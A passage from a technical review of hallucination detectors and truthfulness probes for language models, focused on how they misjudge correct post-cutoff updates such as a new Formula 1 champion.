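*SEReDeEP* keeps the subtraction but replaces both scores, so that two answers with the same meaning and different wording should get similar results. It uses a semantic entropy probe, a small classifier that looks at one internal vector and predicts whether the model's answers would vary in meaning if someone sampled them. Writing $\tilde H$ for the probe's prediction, the new scores are

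$$E_n^{l}=\frac{\tilde H(x_n^{l})-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad P_n^{l}=\big|\tilde H(x_n^{\text{mid},l})-\tilde H(x_n^{l})\big|.$$

The context score is meant to compare, in standard deviations, the predicted entropy at the new token with the predicted entropy at the document tokens it attends to. The memory score is the change in predicted entropy across the feed-forward network (FFN).

The reported gains in AUROC are small:

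| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP → SEReDeEP | HalluRAG, ReDeEP → SEReDeEP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.783 → 0.782 | 0.762 → 0.763 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.699 → 0.703 | 0.707 → 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.761 → 0.784 | 0.693 → 0.712 |

These figures are uncertain because, elsewhere in the paper, ReDeEP's original pair of scores gets an AUROC of only 0.727 for Llama 3 on RAGTruth. That result would make the gain about 0.055 instead of zero, and the paper does not reconcile the two.

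Because the formula subtracts the context score, it also treats a token with higher predicted entropy than the document as less likely to be a hallucination, which is the reverse of how semantic entropy normally works. The paper reports a correlation that supports this direction but doesn't explain it. If the formula works as written, it might flag a correction that the model has only partly adopted less often than ordinary semantic entropy would, though the paper doesn't test such cases.

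### HDM-2 and common knowledge

ReDeEP needs access to the answering model's activations, which users of commercial systems rarely have. *HalluciNot* (Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2025) describes HDM-2, a detector from AIMon Labs that needs only the prompt, the documents and the answer. HDM-2 first checks the answer against the documents, then checks some of the answer's sentences against what the paper calls common knowledge.

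In the document check, HDM-2 gives each token $w$ a score $h_w$ between 0 and 1. A function $f$, such as the maximum or the average, combines the scores within a sentence $s_j$. The sentences that exceed a threshold $t$ form the candidate set

$$G=\{s_j : f(h_w^{s_j})>t\}.$$

Only these sentences go on to the common-knowledge check. In this check, a classifier uses the activations of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with fixed weights, to estimate whether each sentence contradicts widely accepted facts.

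In one of the paper's examples, the document describes the members of Metallica but not where the band comes from. HDM-2 accepts the sentence "Metallica is a musical band that originates from USA" as common knowledge, even though the document doesn't support it, but flags the same sentence when "Canada" replaces "USA". It also flags a sentence that calls Lars Ulrich a guitarist, since the document lists him as the drummer.

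Checking the document before common knowledge helps when the document contains a correct update. Paudel and colleagues give the document priority partly because models have different knowledge cutoffs and companies keep updating their documents. A new fact that the document supports should never reach the common-knowledge check, so the fixed model's outdated knowledge can't cause a false alarm.

An update that is missing from the document gets no such protection. It becomes a candidate, and whether it is flagged then depends on how Qwen-2.5 was trained, not on how the model that wrote the answer was trained. Paudel and colleagues justify using one model to check another with the hypothesis that models trained on similar data represent facts in similar ways. If that is right, the two models probably share outdated facts as well. However, the paper proposes training Qwen-2.5 further on a company's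 own documents, which could also add recent news.

Detectors can also mistake unfamiliar truths for errors. When Paudel and colleagues compared HDM-2 with GPT-4o, their prompt told GPT-4o to answer "Incorrect" if a sentence contained "incorrect, obscure, disputed, or unlikely-to-be-known information". Under that instruction, a true report of yesterday's local news would be marked incorrect. HDM-2's own classifier doesn't use this prompt, but the prompt shows how easily a test of common knowledge can treat little-known facts as false.

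Paudel and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and detection rate, so their results aren't directly comparable with AUROC scores. HDM-2's overall F1 on RAGTruth was 85.0%. For the common-knowledge check, they also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. It was 87.3% on a set of short, simple statements, 80.4% on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and 71.7% on the company's own HDMBench, the set that most resembles the check's intended use.

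### FRANQ and the two branches

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that a true statement is not a hallucination merely because the retrieved text doesn't support it. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the probability that a claim $c$ is true given retrieved passages $r$ by considering two possibilities, that the claim follows from the passages or that it doesn't:

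$$\text{FRANQ}(c)=P_{\text{faithful}}(c,r)\cdot U_{\text{faith}}(c)+\big(1-P_{\text{faithful}}(c,r)\big)\cdot U_{\text{unfaith}}(c).$$

A small model called AlignScore estimates $P_{\text{faithful}}$. The other two terms depend on the kind of answer. GPT-4o first splits long answers into single claims. For each claim, $U_{\text{faith}}$ is the probability the answering model assigns to it with the passages in the prompt, $p(c\mid x,r)$, and $U_{\text{unfaith}}$ is the probability without them, $p(c\mid x)$, which depends on parametric knowledge alone. For short answers, FRANQ uses semantic entropy in the faithful branch and EigV, the rough count of distinct answers from the previous section, in the unfaithful one. The version that did best overall on short answers converts each branch's score into a probability of truth, using curves fitted separately to labelled examples of faithful and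 unfaithful claims.

This table gives AUROC for detecting factual errors in short answers. The single-method rows use two of FRANQ's components on their own.

| Model and method | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, FRANQ | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.821 | 0.877 |
| Llama 3B, EigV | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.816 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3B, AlignScore | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.631 | 0.645 |
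| Falcon 3B, FRANQ | 0.668 | 0.781 | 0.695 | 0.776 |
| Falcon 3B, EigV | 0.651 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.791 |
| Falcon 3B, AlignScore | 0.655 | 0.639 | 0.685 | 0.748 |

FRANQ usually beats EigV, but never by more than 0.034, and it falls slightly behind in three of the eight comparisons. AlignScore's results with Llama are more telling because they show that a detector can measure faithfulness well without reliably detecting factual errors. It detected factual errors only moderately well, although it predicted faithfulness with an AUROC of 0.856 on long answers from the same model.

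On those long answers, FRANQ's AUROC for factual errors was only 0.641. Among claims that the passages did not support, the memory score's AUROC was 0.667 and AlignScore's was 0.477. The memory score is therefore somewhat useful for judging claims that go beyond the document.

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested wrong documents by having GPT-4o rewrite half of the passages for the short questions with plausible errors, such as altered dates or names. They found that the model's memory then worked best as the score in the *faithful* branch, because it shows how plausible the retrieved claim is given what the model learned. They measured success by the prediction rejection ratio, which is about 0 for a random ranking of answers and 1 for a perfect one. FRANQ scored 0.478, compared with 0.447 for semantic entropy and roughly zero for AlignScore.

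### Two documents, four answers

In the Formula 1 example, the model had learned that Verstappen was champion and received a correct article that named Norris. Suppose someone else asks it who won the 2023 title and supplies a faulty article that names Sergio Pérez, when the winner was Verstappen. In both cases, the model can follow the article or keep the answer it learned.

The table shows what each design implies when the model is confident in its answer. In the last column, FRANQ uses the model's memory as the score in the faithful branch. This choice worked best with corrupted passages.

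| Article and answer | True? | ReDeEP | HDM-2 | FRANQ, standard | FRANQ, memory in the faithful branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct update, "Norris" | yes | passes | passes | passes | flags |
| Correct update, "Verstappen" | no | flags | unclear | passes | passes |
| Wrong article, "Pérez" | no | passes | passes | passes | flags |
| Wrong article, "Verstappen" | yes | flags | unclear | passes | passes |

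No column is right in all four rows. "Norris" and "Pérez" look alike to these detectors, since both match the article and contradict what the model learned. The two "Verstappen" answers also look alike. (A stronger conflict wouldn't settle which source is wrong either, as a later section explains.)

Some numbers for FRANQ's long-answer version, which uses memory in the unfaithful branch, show how these results can arise. Suppose AlignScore gives "Norris" a faithfulness of 0.95, the model's calibrated confidence with the article is 0.90, and its confidence from memory is 0.02. The standard score is

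$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.02=0.856.$$

For a stale "Verstappen" with a faithfulness of 0.05, a confidence of 0.10 with the article and 0.95 from memory, it is

$$0.05\times0.10+0.95\times0.95\approx0.908.$$

The outdated answer looks slightly more likely to be true than the correct one. If a memory-based score replaces the one in the faithful branch, the score for "Norris" falls to 0.02. The change that helps FRANQ catch the false "Pérez" would therefore also make it flag "Norris", the true update, so an operator would need to know in advance whether to trust the documents.

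HDM-2 has two unclear entries because Paudel and colleagues don't specify whether the document or common knowledge prevails when they conflict. "Verstappen" contradicts the article, so it goes to the common-knowledge check, where it would probably pass. If common knowledge can clear a sentence that contradicts the document, HDM-2 misses the stale error but accepts the true answer about 2023. If the document prevails, it flags both answers.

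The entries for ReDeEP are also less certain than they look. When a model answers "Norris" after its FFNs have pushed towards "Verstappen", the memory score may rise even though the answer is right. ReDeEP might also miss a stale answer, especially in the chunk version, because an embedding model may place similar sentences like "Verstappen is the champion" and "Norris is the champion" close together.

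Only part of the table has experimental support, and none of the four papers tests correct updates separately. Sun and colleagues and *SEReDeEP* measured how well their scores detect unfaithful answers, and Paudel and colleagues did the same for HDM-2, but none of them separated the questions on which the document contradicted the model's belief. Sun and colleagues also compared hallucinations with truthful answers that the model could give without the document, and found that the truthful answers used the context more and had smaller memory scores. Those answers differ from correct updates, in which the document contradicts the model's belief. The corrupted-passage test by Fadeeva and colleagues comes closest to the wrong-article rows, but it reports one result for all the questions together.

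Using such a score to change the answer also risks making a correct answer wrong. Sun and colleagues also describe a method that strengthens the copying heads and weakens the FFNs whenever the hallucination score gets too high. This should push the model towards "Norris" when the article is correct, but from a correct "Verstappen" to "Pérez" when the article is wrong.

### Faithfulness labels and true updates

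A benchmark that labels answers by their faithfulness to the documents marks "Norris" and "Pérez" as good answers and both "Verstappen" answers as hallucinations. These labels match the truth only if the documents are correct.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions where either its memory or the document is right, but not both, and it follows the document 80% of the time, whether or not the document is right. A perfect faithfulness detector flags the 200 answers that depart from the document. If 900 of the documents are right, 180 of the flagged answers are false, and the detector misses 80 false answers that follow the document. If only 500 are right, half of the flagged answers and half of the unflagged ones are false, so a flag carries no information about truth. The detector's AUROC against the faithfulness labels is 1 in both cases.

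Even when every document is correct, a faithfulness label doesn't show what the model had learned beforehand. A high AUROC could come entirely from documents that agree with the model's memory or cover subjects it had learned nothing about. Measuring false alarms on correct updates would also require the model's answers without the documents.

Of these papers, only the one by Fadeeva and colleagues labels factuality separately from faithfulness. HDMBench partly separates them by using different labels for sentences that the context supports, sentences that general knowledge supports, and hallucinations, but a sentence copied from a wrong document still counts as supported by the context. The language model DeepSeek R1 produced the labels and humans checked only a subset, so R1 could have labelled a true update as a hallucination if the update was missing from the document and R1 had never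 learned it.

Fadeeva and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label each claim in their long answers for truth and for support in the passages. People then rechecked every claim labeled false or unverifiable. This was necessary because only about 40% of those labels were right, compared with 90% of the "true" labels.

Under the separate labels, 63% of Llama 3B's claims were unfaithful to the passages, but only about 9% were false or unverifiable, so at least 85% of the unfaithful claims must have been true. This gap is partly due to the prompt, which instructed the model to draw equally on the passages and its own knowledge.

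This dataset still provides little evidence about updates, because fewer than 5% of its claims contradict the passages. The passages also come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is older than the models. If a fact had changed since then, the passage would usually be outdated and the model's memory newer, which is the reverse of a correct update.

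## Truthfulness probes and what the model believes

A faithfulness score can show that an answer matches its document, but not that the document is right. Truthfulness probes are small classifiers meant to detect whether a statement is true from a model's internal activations. They can help when a model states a falsehood even though its activations carry signs of the right answer. But when a document correctly contradicts what the model learned, the activations may carry signs of the wrong answer.

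### Making a probe

A researcher starts with statements labelled true or false and runs each one through the model. For each statement $x$, the researcher records the activation vector $h_\ell(x)$ at one layer $\ell$ and one token, usually the last token of the statement. Logistic regression then finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$p(x)=\sigma\big(w^\top h_\ell(x)+b\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

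is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The language model itself doesn't change. The vector $w$ is often known as a truth direction, because moving an activation along it raises the reading $p(x)$.

Building a probe takes little data. *Inside-Out* (2025) used 2,000 question-answer pairs and found that 1,000 worked almost as well. It trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on a separate development set. A simpler method, which needs no regression, sets $w$ to the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used this difference of means and found that the direction stayed much the same after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

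Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but a two-dimensional example can show how a true statement falls on the false side of the boundary. Suppose the two true training statements below have activations $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and the two false ones have $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The averages are $(2,2)$ and $(0,0)$, so $w=(2,2)$. If the boundary passes through their midpoint, $(1,1)$, the score before applying $\sigma$ is $2h_1+2h_2-4$. The last two rows are test statements from January 2026, for a model whose training ended while Verstappen was champion.

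| Statement | True? | Activation | Score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France." | yes | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| "Water contains hydrogen." | yes | (1, 3) | 4 | 0.98 |
| "Rome is the capital of France." | no | (1, −1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| "Water contains neon." | no | (−1, 1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| "Verstappen is the reigning champion." | no | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.98 |
| "Norris is the reigning champion." | yes | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

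The probe makes no mistakes on its training statements but gets both new ones wrong. Adding the Norris sentence to the training set with the label "true" and recomputing the averages raises the sentence's reading only to 0.35. Logistic regression could move the boundary far enough to accept it. But the model has learned that neither Norris nor Oscar Piastri is champion, so it might also place "Piastri is the reigning champion" at $(0,1)$, in which case no classifier could accept one sentence and reject the other.

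### Labels from the world, activations from the training data

A probe's labels describe the world, but its inputs are activations, which depend on weights that stopped changing when training ended. A model trained before December 2025 has the same weights whether Norris or Piastri wins the Formula 1 title that month. Any given sentence therefore produces the same activations and the same probe score in either case, even "Norris is the reigning champion", which is true only if Norris wins.

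A probe could still do better than chance on news. Activations can carry hints about what was likely to happen, such as the fact that Norris was already a leading driver. A flexible probe trained on labels collected after the cutoff could also memorise the recent facts in its training set. Neither the hints nor the memorised facts would let it check a surprising event that came later.

High accuracy can't show whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's beliefs. If a model has learned the right answer for 950 of 1,000 test statements, a probe that reproduced the model's beliefs would be 95% accurate. Researchers sometimes deliberately choose statements that the model is likely to judge correctly. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that Marks and Tegmark chose some statements because they were simple enough that their models would probably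 understand them. Many later probes use Marks and Tegmark's 2023 datasets. Like other test sets built from old facts, these datasets contain few statements on which the model's beliefs differ from the truth.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed one way a truth direction could arise. They trained a small one-layer model on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In most sequences both attributes were the usual ones for their subjects, and in the rest both were random. Detecting that the first attribute is wrong therefore helps the model predict the second. "True" here means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data.

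Let $g(x)$ be the attribute memorised for subject $x$, and let $s$ be the subject whose memorised attribute is the stated one, $y$. After the model has processed $x$ and $y$, its activations contain a sum that, with every coefficient set to 1, is

$$(e_s-e_x)+(u_{g(x)}-u_y),$$

where the $e$ and $u$ vectors stand for tokens on the input and output sides. If the stated attribute is the memorised one, $s$ is $x$ and $g(x)$ is $y$, so both brackets are zero. The squared length of the sum is therefore 0 for a memorised pair and 4 for any other. (With unequal coefficients the terms may cancel only partly, but the sum is still shorter for a memorised pair.) A normalisation step then turns this difference in length into one that a linear classifier can pick up.

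In this model, a truth direction comes from comparing the statement with memory. If the model has memorised Verstappen as the champion, "Norris" leaves the terms uncancelled, just as a false name would. The model memorised the facts in about 1,000 training batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and doubt that large models use exactly this mechanism. Their result does show that a truth direction can form when the training data is the only standard of truth.

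### Do probes read beliefs at all?

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that the probes of the time might not detect belief, let alone truth. According to Schouten and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated two well-known probing studies and found that the probes failed on negated statements, even when the training data included them. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that negation reduced one of these probes, SAPLMA, to chance accuracy. The probe may have learned a feature like "true and contains no negation", which matches truth only when every statement is affirmative.

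Their conceptual objection concerns how to isolate truth from everything that goes with it. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), for example, needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ get readings that satisfy

$$p(x^+)+p(x^-)=1.$$

Truth meets this condition, but other features can too. For example, whether most people believe a statement may meet it, since people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. In a separate critique the same year, Farquhar and others proved that probes for arbitrary features can meet the CCS objective equally well.

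Later work addresses parts of this criticism. To deal with the negation problem, Schouten and colleagues score each statement twice, once labelled "correct" ($x^+$) and once labelled "incorrect" ($x^-$), and combine the readings as $\tfrac12\big(1-p(x^-)+p(x^+)\big)$. A probe that detected only the word "incorrect" would then give every statement the same score. Marks and Tegmark found that shifting a model's activations along a truth direction made it more likely to call false statements true, which suggests that the model uses that direction. These experiments still don't distinguish truth from what most people believe.

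Schouten and colleagues respond with a weaker claim. They accept that a model's beliefs are hard to separate from commonly held ones, and consider their results useful whichever the probe detects. The distinction makes little difference for correct updates, because what the model believes, what most people believed when the training texts appeared and what those texts repeated most often would all favour Verstappen.

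The choice matters more for unfamiliar truths. If a probe measures belief, its output should be near the middle when the model has learned nothing about a claim. But Azaria and Mitchell found that the readings of their probe, SAPLMA, also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. An obscure name could therefore shift such a probe's reading even if the model had learned nothing about the claim.

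### Readings that predict what the model does next

Models that take back their own answers provide evidence for the belief interpretation. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked models questions that tend to produce errors, such as naming a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but give a different birthplace for her when asked separately. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, so in principle it had learned enough to withdraw all of them. The three main models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, withdrew between 1.5% and 26%.

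Yang and Jia trained the probe on 2,400 question-answer pairs from three ordinary quiz datasets, half of them with wrong answers written by GPT-4-turbo, and then tested it on questions it had not seen. Its readings poorly separated the models' correct answers from their wrong ones. They were much better at predicting which answers a model would withdraw, and were low before withdrawals. The same pattern appeared in a 70-billion-parameter model.

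To test whether the probe's reading reflects something that causes models to withdraw answers, Yang and Jia shifted the activations at the last token of the answer. Shifting them toward "false" made the models withdraw more than 70% of their answers, right or wrong, and shifting them toward "true" almost eliminated withdrawals. This is good evidence that the direction influences whether a model withdraws an answer. It also suggests that a low reading on a correct update could do harm even if no detector uses it, because the model might withdraw "Norris" after giving it. Yang and Jia didn't test that case.

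Their results also complicate the belief interpretation. The probe often misjudged answers even though the correct verdict on each one matched what the model said when asked directly. A probe's reading can therefore differ from the model's parametric knowledge as well as from the facts. Yang and Jia call the reading a momentary belief, meaning the model's judgement while it produces the answer. If the model's stored belief is Verstappen, a low reading for "Norris" is likely but not guaranteed.

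Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether truthfulness probe readings change when a model speaks as someone with outdated beliefs. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, and it passed every identity check. They then gave it false claims that the character would have accepted, for example that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. For all 15 characters, the claims the character would have accepted scored only slightly higher than the others and stayed outside the range of true statements.

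The aether claim was once accepted science, and a model's training texts describe both the theory and its rejection. A low reading for the claim shows that probes don't favour claims just because they are old. The reading can reflect a correction that was in the training data. This is encouraging for facts that changed well before the training cutoff, but it doesn't help with later changes.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Their figures give some support to this worry. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, false but plausible claims from the characters' eras scored about 0.38 before any character training. If likelihood raises the scores of such claims, it should also lower the score of an implausible truth, such as the capture of a sitting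 president. However, they found that the direction separating the two groups of claims was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the probe was not just detecting what the character would say.

### When the prompt supplies the fact

A document in the prompt changes the activations but not the weights, so the argument about two versions of December 2025 no longer applies. The activations could now contain the information the probe lacked. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) was an early attempt to probe for facts that a text sets up, such as whether a chest in a story is empty. It counted a fact as true if it was true in the story, so a similar probe could rate "Norris is the reigning champion" as true because an article in the prompt states it.

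Schouten and colleagues measured how much context changes a probe's reading of whether a statement is true in general. They took school science questions, placed relevant facts before a proposed answer, and probed the activations of several models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. For Llama-2 7B, a logistic-regression probe trained without such facts gave average readings of 0.78 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones. When the prompt called the same facts incorrect, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41. Training the probe on prompts that included the facts changed the averages to 0.92 and 0.10 when the facts were not called incorrect.

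Irrelevant text also changed the readings. For the probe trained without the facts, strings of random characters changed the reading 1.04 times as much as the relevant facts did, and unrelated facts changed it 0.90 times as much. Training with the facts in place lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. A higher reading after someone adds a document therefore doesn't show that the document's content caused the rise. Random documents could similarly lower sampling entropy.

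Accepting these facts seldom required a model to give up something it had learned. The closest case is the prompt that labeled true facts as incorrect, which weakened the readings but did not reverse them on average. In its later layers, instruction-tuned OLMo tended to treat earlier statements as true more than the base version did. An assistant may therefore be somewhat more likely to accept a correction, but it may also accept a fabrication.

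An effect in the opposite direction is also possible. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B was about 4.6 times as likely to complete a true sentence correctly after two true sentences as after two false ones. If a model represents recent events as false, an article that reports several of them could lower the model's confidence in the rest of the page. This is speculative, because the false sentences in the experiment really were false.

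### A reading that rises with the wrong answer

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracks how a probe's reading changes during a conversation. Tran fitted the probe to a model's first answers, froze it, and applied it again after the user asked again, agreed, or supplied a correct or incorrect answer. The table gives the average changes in the reading for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA questions.

| User's reply | What the model did | Change in reading |
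|---|---|---|
| Asked again | kept a wrong answer | +0.38 |
| Supplied the correct answer | switched from wrong to correct | +0.64 |
| Supplied the correct answer | still gave a wrong answer | +0.27 |
| Supplied a wrong answer | switched from correct to wrong | −0.35 |

Tran concludes that the probe's reading follows the answer the model keeps. If the reading tracked truth, it shouldn't rise when a model repeats an error. The third row is particularly relevant to updates, because the reading rose even though the model hadn't adopted the right answer the user had supplied.

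These numbers exaggerate the effect. The probe fitted its training questions perfectly, so it scored wrong answers near 0 and right ones near 1, and almost any disturbance would move those scores toward the middle. Tran therefore refitted the probe and scored only questions it had not seen. For repeated errors on Qwen2.5-7B, the rise was still 0.32, and probes trained on shuffled labels never matched it. On Llama-3-8B, the rise was smaller, at 0.20 when the user asked again and 0.12 when the user agreed. The result did not replicate on four other models, and on some of them the reading fell. The analysis was also exploratory, so the reading's tendency to follow the kept answer is best treated as a property of one model, with some support from a second.

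After models had repeated an error, Tran also gave them a sentence retrieved from TriviaQA's evidence documents. Across four models, a sentence that contained the answer corrected 67–76% of the errors, while one that lacked it corrected at most 12% by the main scoring method. A correct document can clearly change an answer. Tran reports no probe readings for this test, and it remains uncertain whether such a document changes the reading in the way a detector needs.

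The rise of 0.64 suggests that an article would raise the reading for "Norris" once the model adopts that answer. But a fabricated article that persuaded the model to answer "Piastri" might raise the reading for that answer just as much. A fair test would compare the two articles and an irrelevant one of the same length, and report the readings separately for adopted and rejected answers. Tran also cites a 2026 study by Sarkar and others in which one model's assertion shifted another model's internal representation of whether a claim was true, and an assertion doesn't have to be correct to have that effect.

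### Outside the training data

A probe that flags recent truths could be reading an outdated belief or failing on unfamiliar material. Dubanowska and colleagues found that detectors that use activations can fail severely on unfamiliar material. They trained or tuned several on RAGTruth, the collection of document-based answers that Sun and colleagues used for ReDeEP, then tested them on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The table gives AUROC for Llama-2 7B.

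| Detector | RAGTruth | Tuned on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP, token version | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Even the RAGTruth scores overstate how well the detectors work. In one of the dataset's three tasks, a model turns structured data into text. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2 7B's answers to this task, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. A rule that flags all answers to the data task, and only those, scores 0.71. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's token version scored only 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40. A linear probe could also identify the data task perfectly from the activations, so a detector could score well by learning the prompt's format instead of learning to recognise hallucinations.

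Probes seem to transfer better on simple true and false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on plain text and applied them to statements inside a chat prompt. AUROC was 0.99 at one layer of Qwen 3 8B and 0.92 at a late layer of Llama 3.3 70B, but it fell to chance at Llama's layers 24–30. A probe moved from plain text to a chat system could therefore give meaningless readings at the wrong layer, for old and new facts alike.

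Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that when a test contains only easy older questions and recent ones, the questions a model answers correctly are nearly the same as those about events before its cutoff. A probe trained to predict correct answers may then learn to detect recent dates instead, and nearly all the recent questions in Kazei's test named a year. To separate correctness from recency, Kazei added obscure older questions that a model would often get wrong. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known older questions, 33% of the obscure older ones and 19.5% of those about events after the cutoff.

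Kazei compared the probe with classifiers that used only the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. On all 784 questions, the activations added 2.4 percentage points of accuracy over the best of these classifiers, which was within the noise. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse. The activations added 7.4 points when predicting whether this model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Llama 3.2 3B had a stronger correctness signal on two other question sets, and its probe kept about 81% of its advantage over majority guessing when Kazei moved it between datasets. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, that advantage largely disappeared.

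This confound could cause false alarms in a system with retrieval. Suppose a developer trains a probe on answers that a model gave from memory, when most of its answers about recent events were wrong. The probe learns that recent topics go with errors. Once the system starts supplying documents, many of those answers become correct, but the probe may keep flagging them because of the date. New training examples with correct, document-based answers about recent events would be the obvious remedy. (Probes on models fine-tuned on new facts raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

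### The test that is missing

Nobody seems to have published the central test, which is to measure truth readings for true statements about events after a model's cutoff. The closest published work is Kazei's, whose set includes 488 questions about such events, but the probe reads the activations before the model answers and predicts whether it will answer correctly or refuse. It doesn't score a finished claim such as "Norris is the reigning champion", so it provides no false positive rate for true claims. Kazei also didn't verify the reference answers to 400 of the recent questions.

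Testing whether a probe tracks what the model believes would involve training it on older statements, then applying it to matched claims from before and after the model's training cutoff. The test would separate correct updates, which contradict what the model learned, from unfamiliar truths, which the model never learned. If the probe tracks belief, outdated claims should score high, and correct updates should score about as low as false substitutes. Unfamiliar truths should score nearer the middle, unless the scores mainly reflect how famous the subject is or how the claim is worded.

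Running the same sentences through a later version of the model, trained after the events, would be a useful control. Each version would need its own probe, trained on the same older statements. If "Norris" scored higher in the later version while matched false names still scored low, the early false alarm would probably be due to what the first model had learned. If "Norris" scored low in both versions, the wording or some other feature of the sentence would be a better explanation.

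## What fine-tuning on new facts does to the signals

A developer can try to teach a model that Norris is champion by training it further on texts that mention his title. This changes the model's weights, and therefore the activations that a truthfulness probe uses, so the probe may start to classify the claim as true. The same training can also make the model less accurate on other subjects, and it leaves traces that might lead a detector to wrongly classify claims as false.

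### Losing old facts while learning new ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how well a model already knew the answers. They asked each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact HighlyKnown if the model always answered correctly and Unknown if it never did, with MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown in between. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its errors on questions about other facts rose roughly linearly with the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping the training early limited these errors, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

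Their Unknown category doesn't separate correct updates from unfamiliar truths, because in both cases the model never gives the right answer.

Later studies have confirmed the main result. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled experiments that found the same effect in long answers and for single claims in instruction data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced it on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and looked for the cause. They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested whether it forgot other HighlyKnown facts that were held back from training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts.

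The table shows the final accuracy in percent when they trained different parts of this model.

| Parts trained | New facts | Held-back old facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward networks only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8 |

The last row shows that fine-tuning does little harm if the data contains nothing new. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. This fits the assumption behind ReDeEP's memory score, which is that feed-forward networks store much of a model's knowledge.

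Forgetting turned out to be largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty, called self-distillation, for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy of the model:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}.$$

The first term rewards learning the training texts. The second measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the copy. With this penalty, accuracy on the held-back facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, reduced the errors more simply by adding a small number of known facts late in training.

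### Which old facts suffer

To find out which facts are at risk, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the locations of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the invented names, but with the codes it never fell by more than 4 points.

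Their explanation treats the model's memory as a store that links a representation of each subject, $k$, to an output vector for each answer, $u$. A training step on a new subject with answer $a$ changes the model's score for any answer $y$ about an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{old})=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\cdot\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece by 3 points relative to Italy for Bergadena itself, and that Italy leads Greece by 2 points for Milan. Kaplan and colleagues measured an average similarity to real cities of 0.71 for the name-like places and 0.45 for the codes. With an overlap of 0.71, Greece gains 2.1 points on Milan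 and overtakes Italy. With 0.45 it gains about 1.4 and doesn't. Real training takes many such steps, so this is only an illustration.

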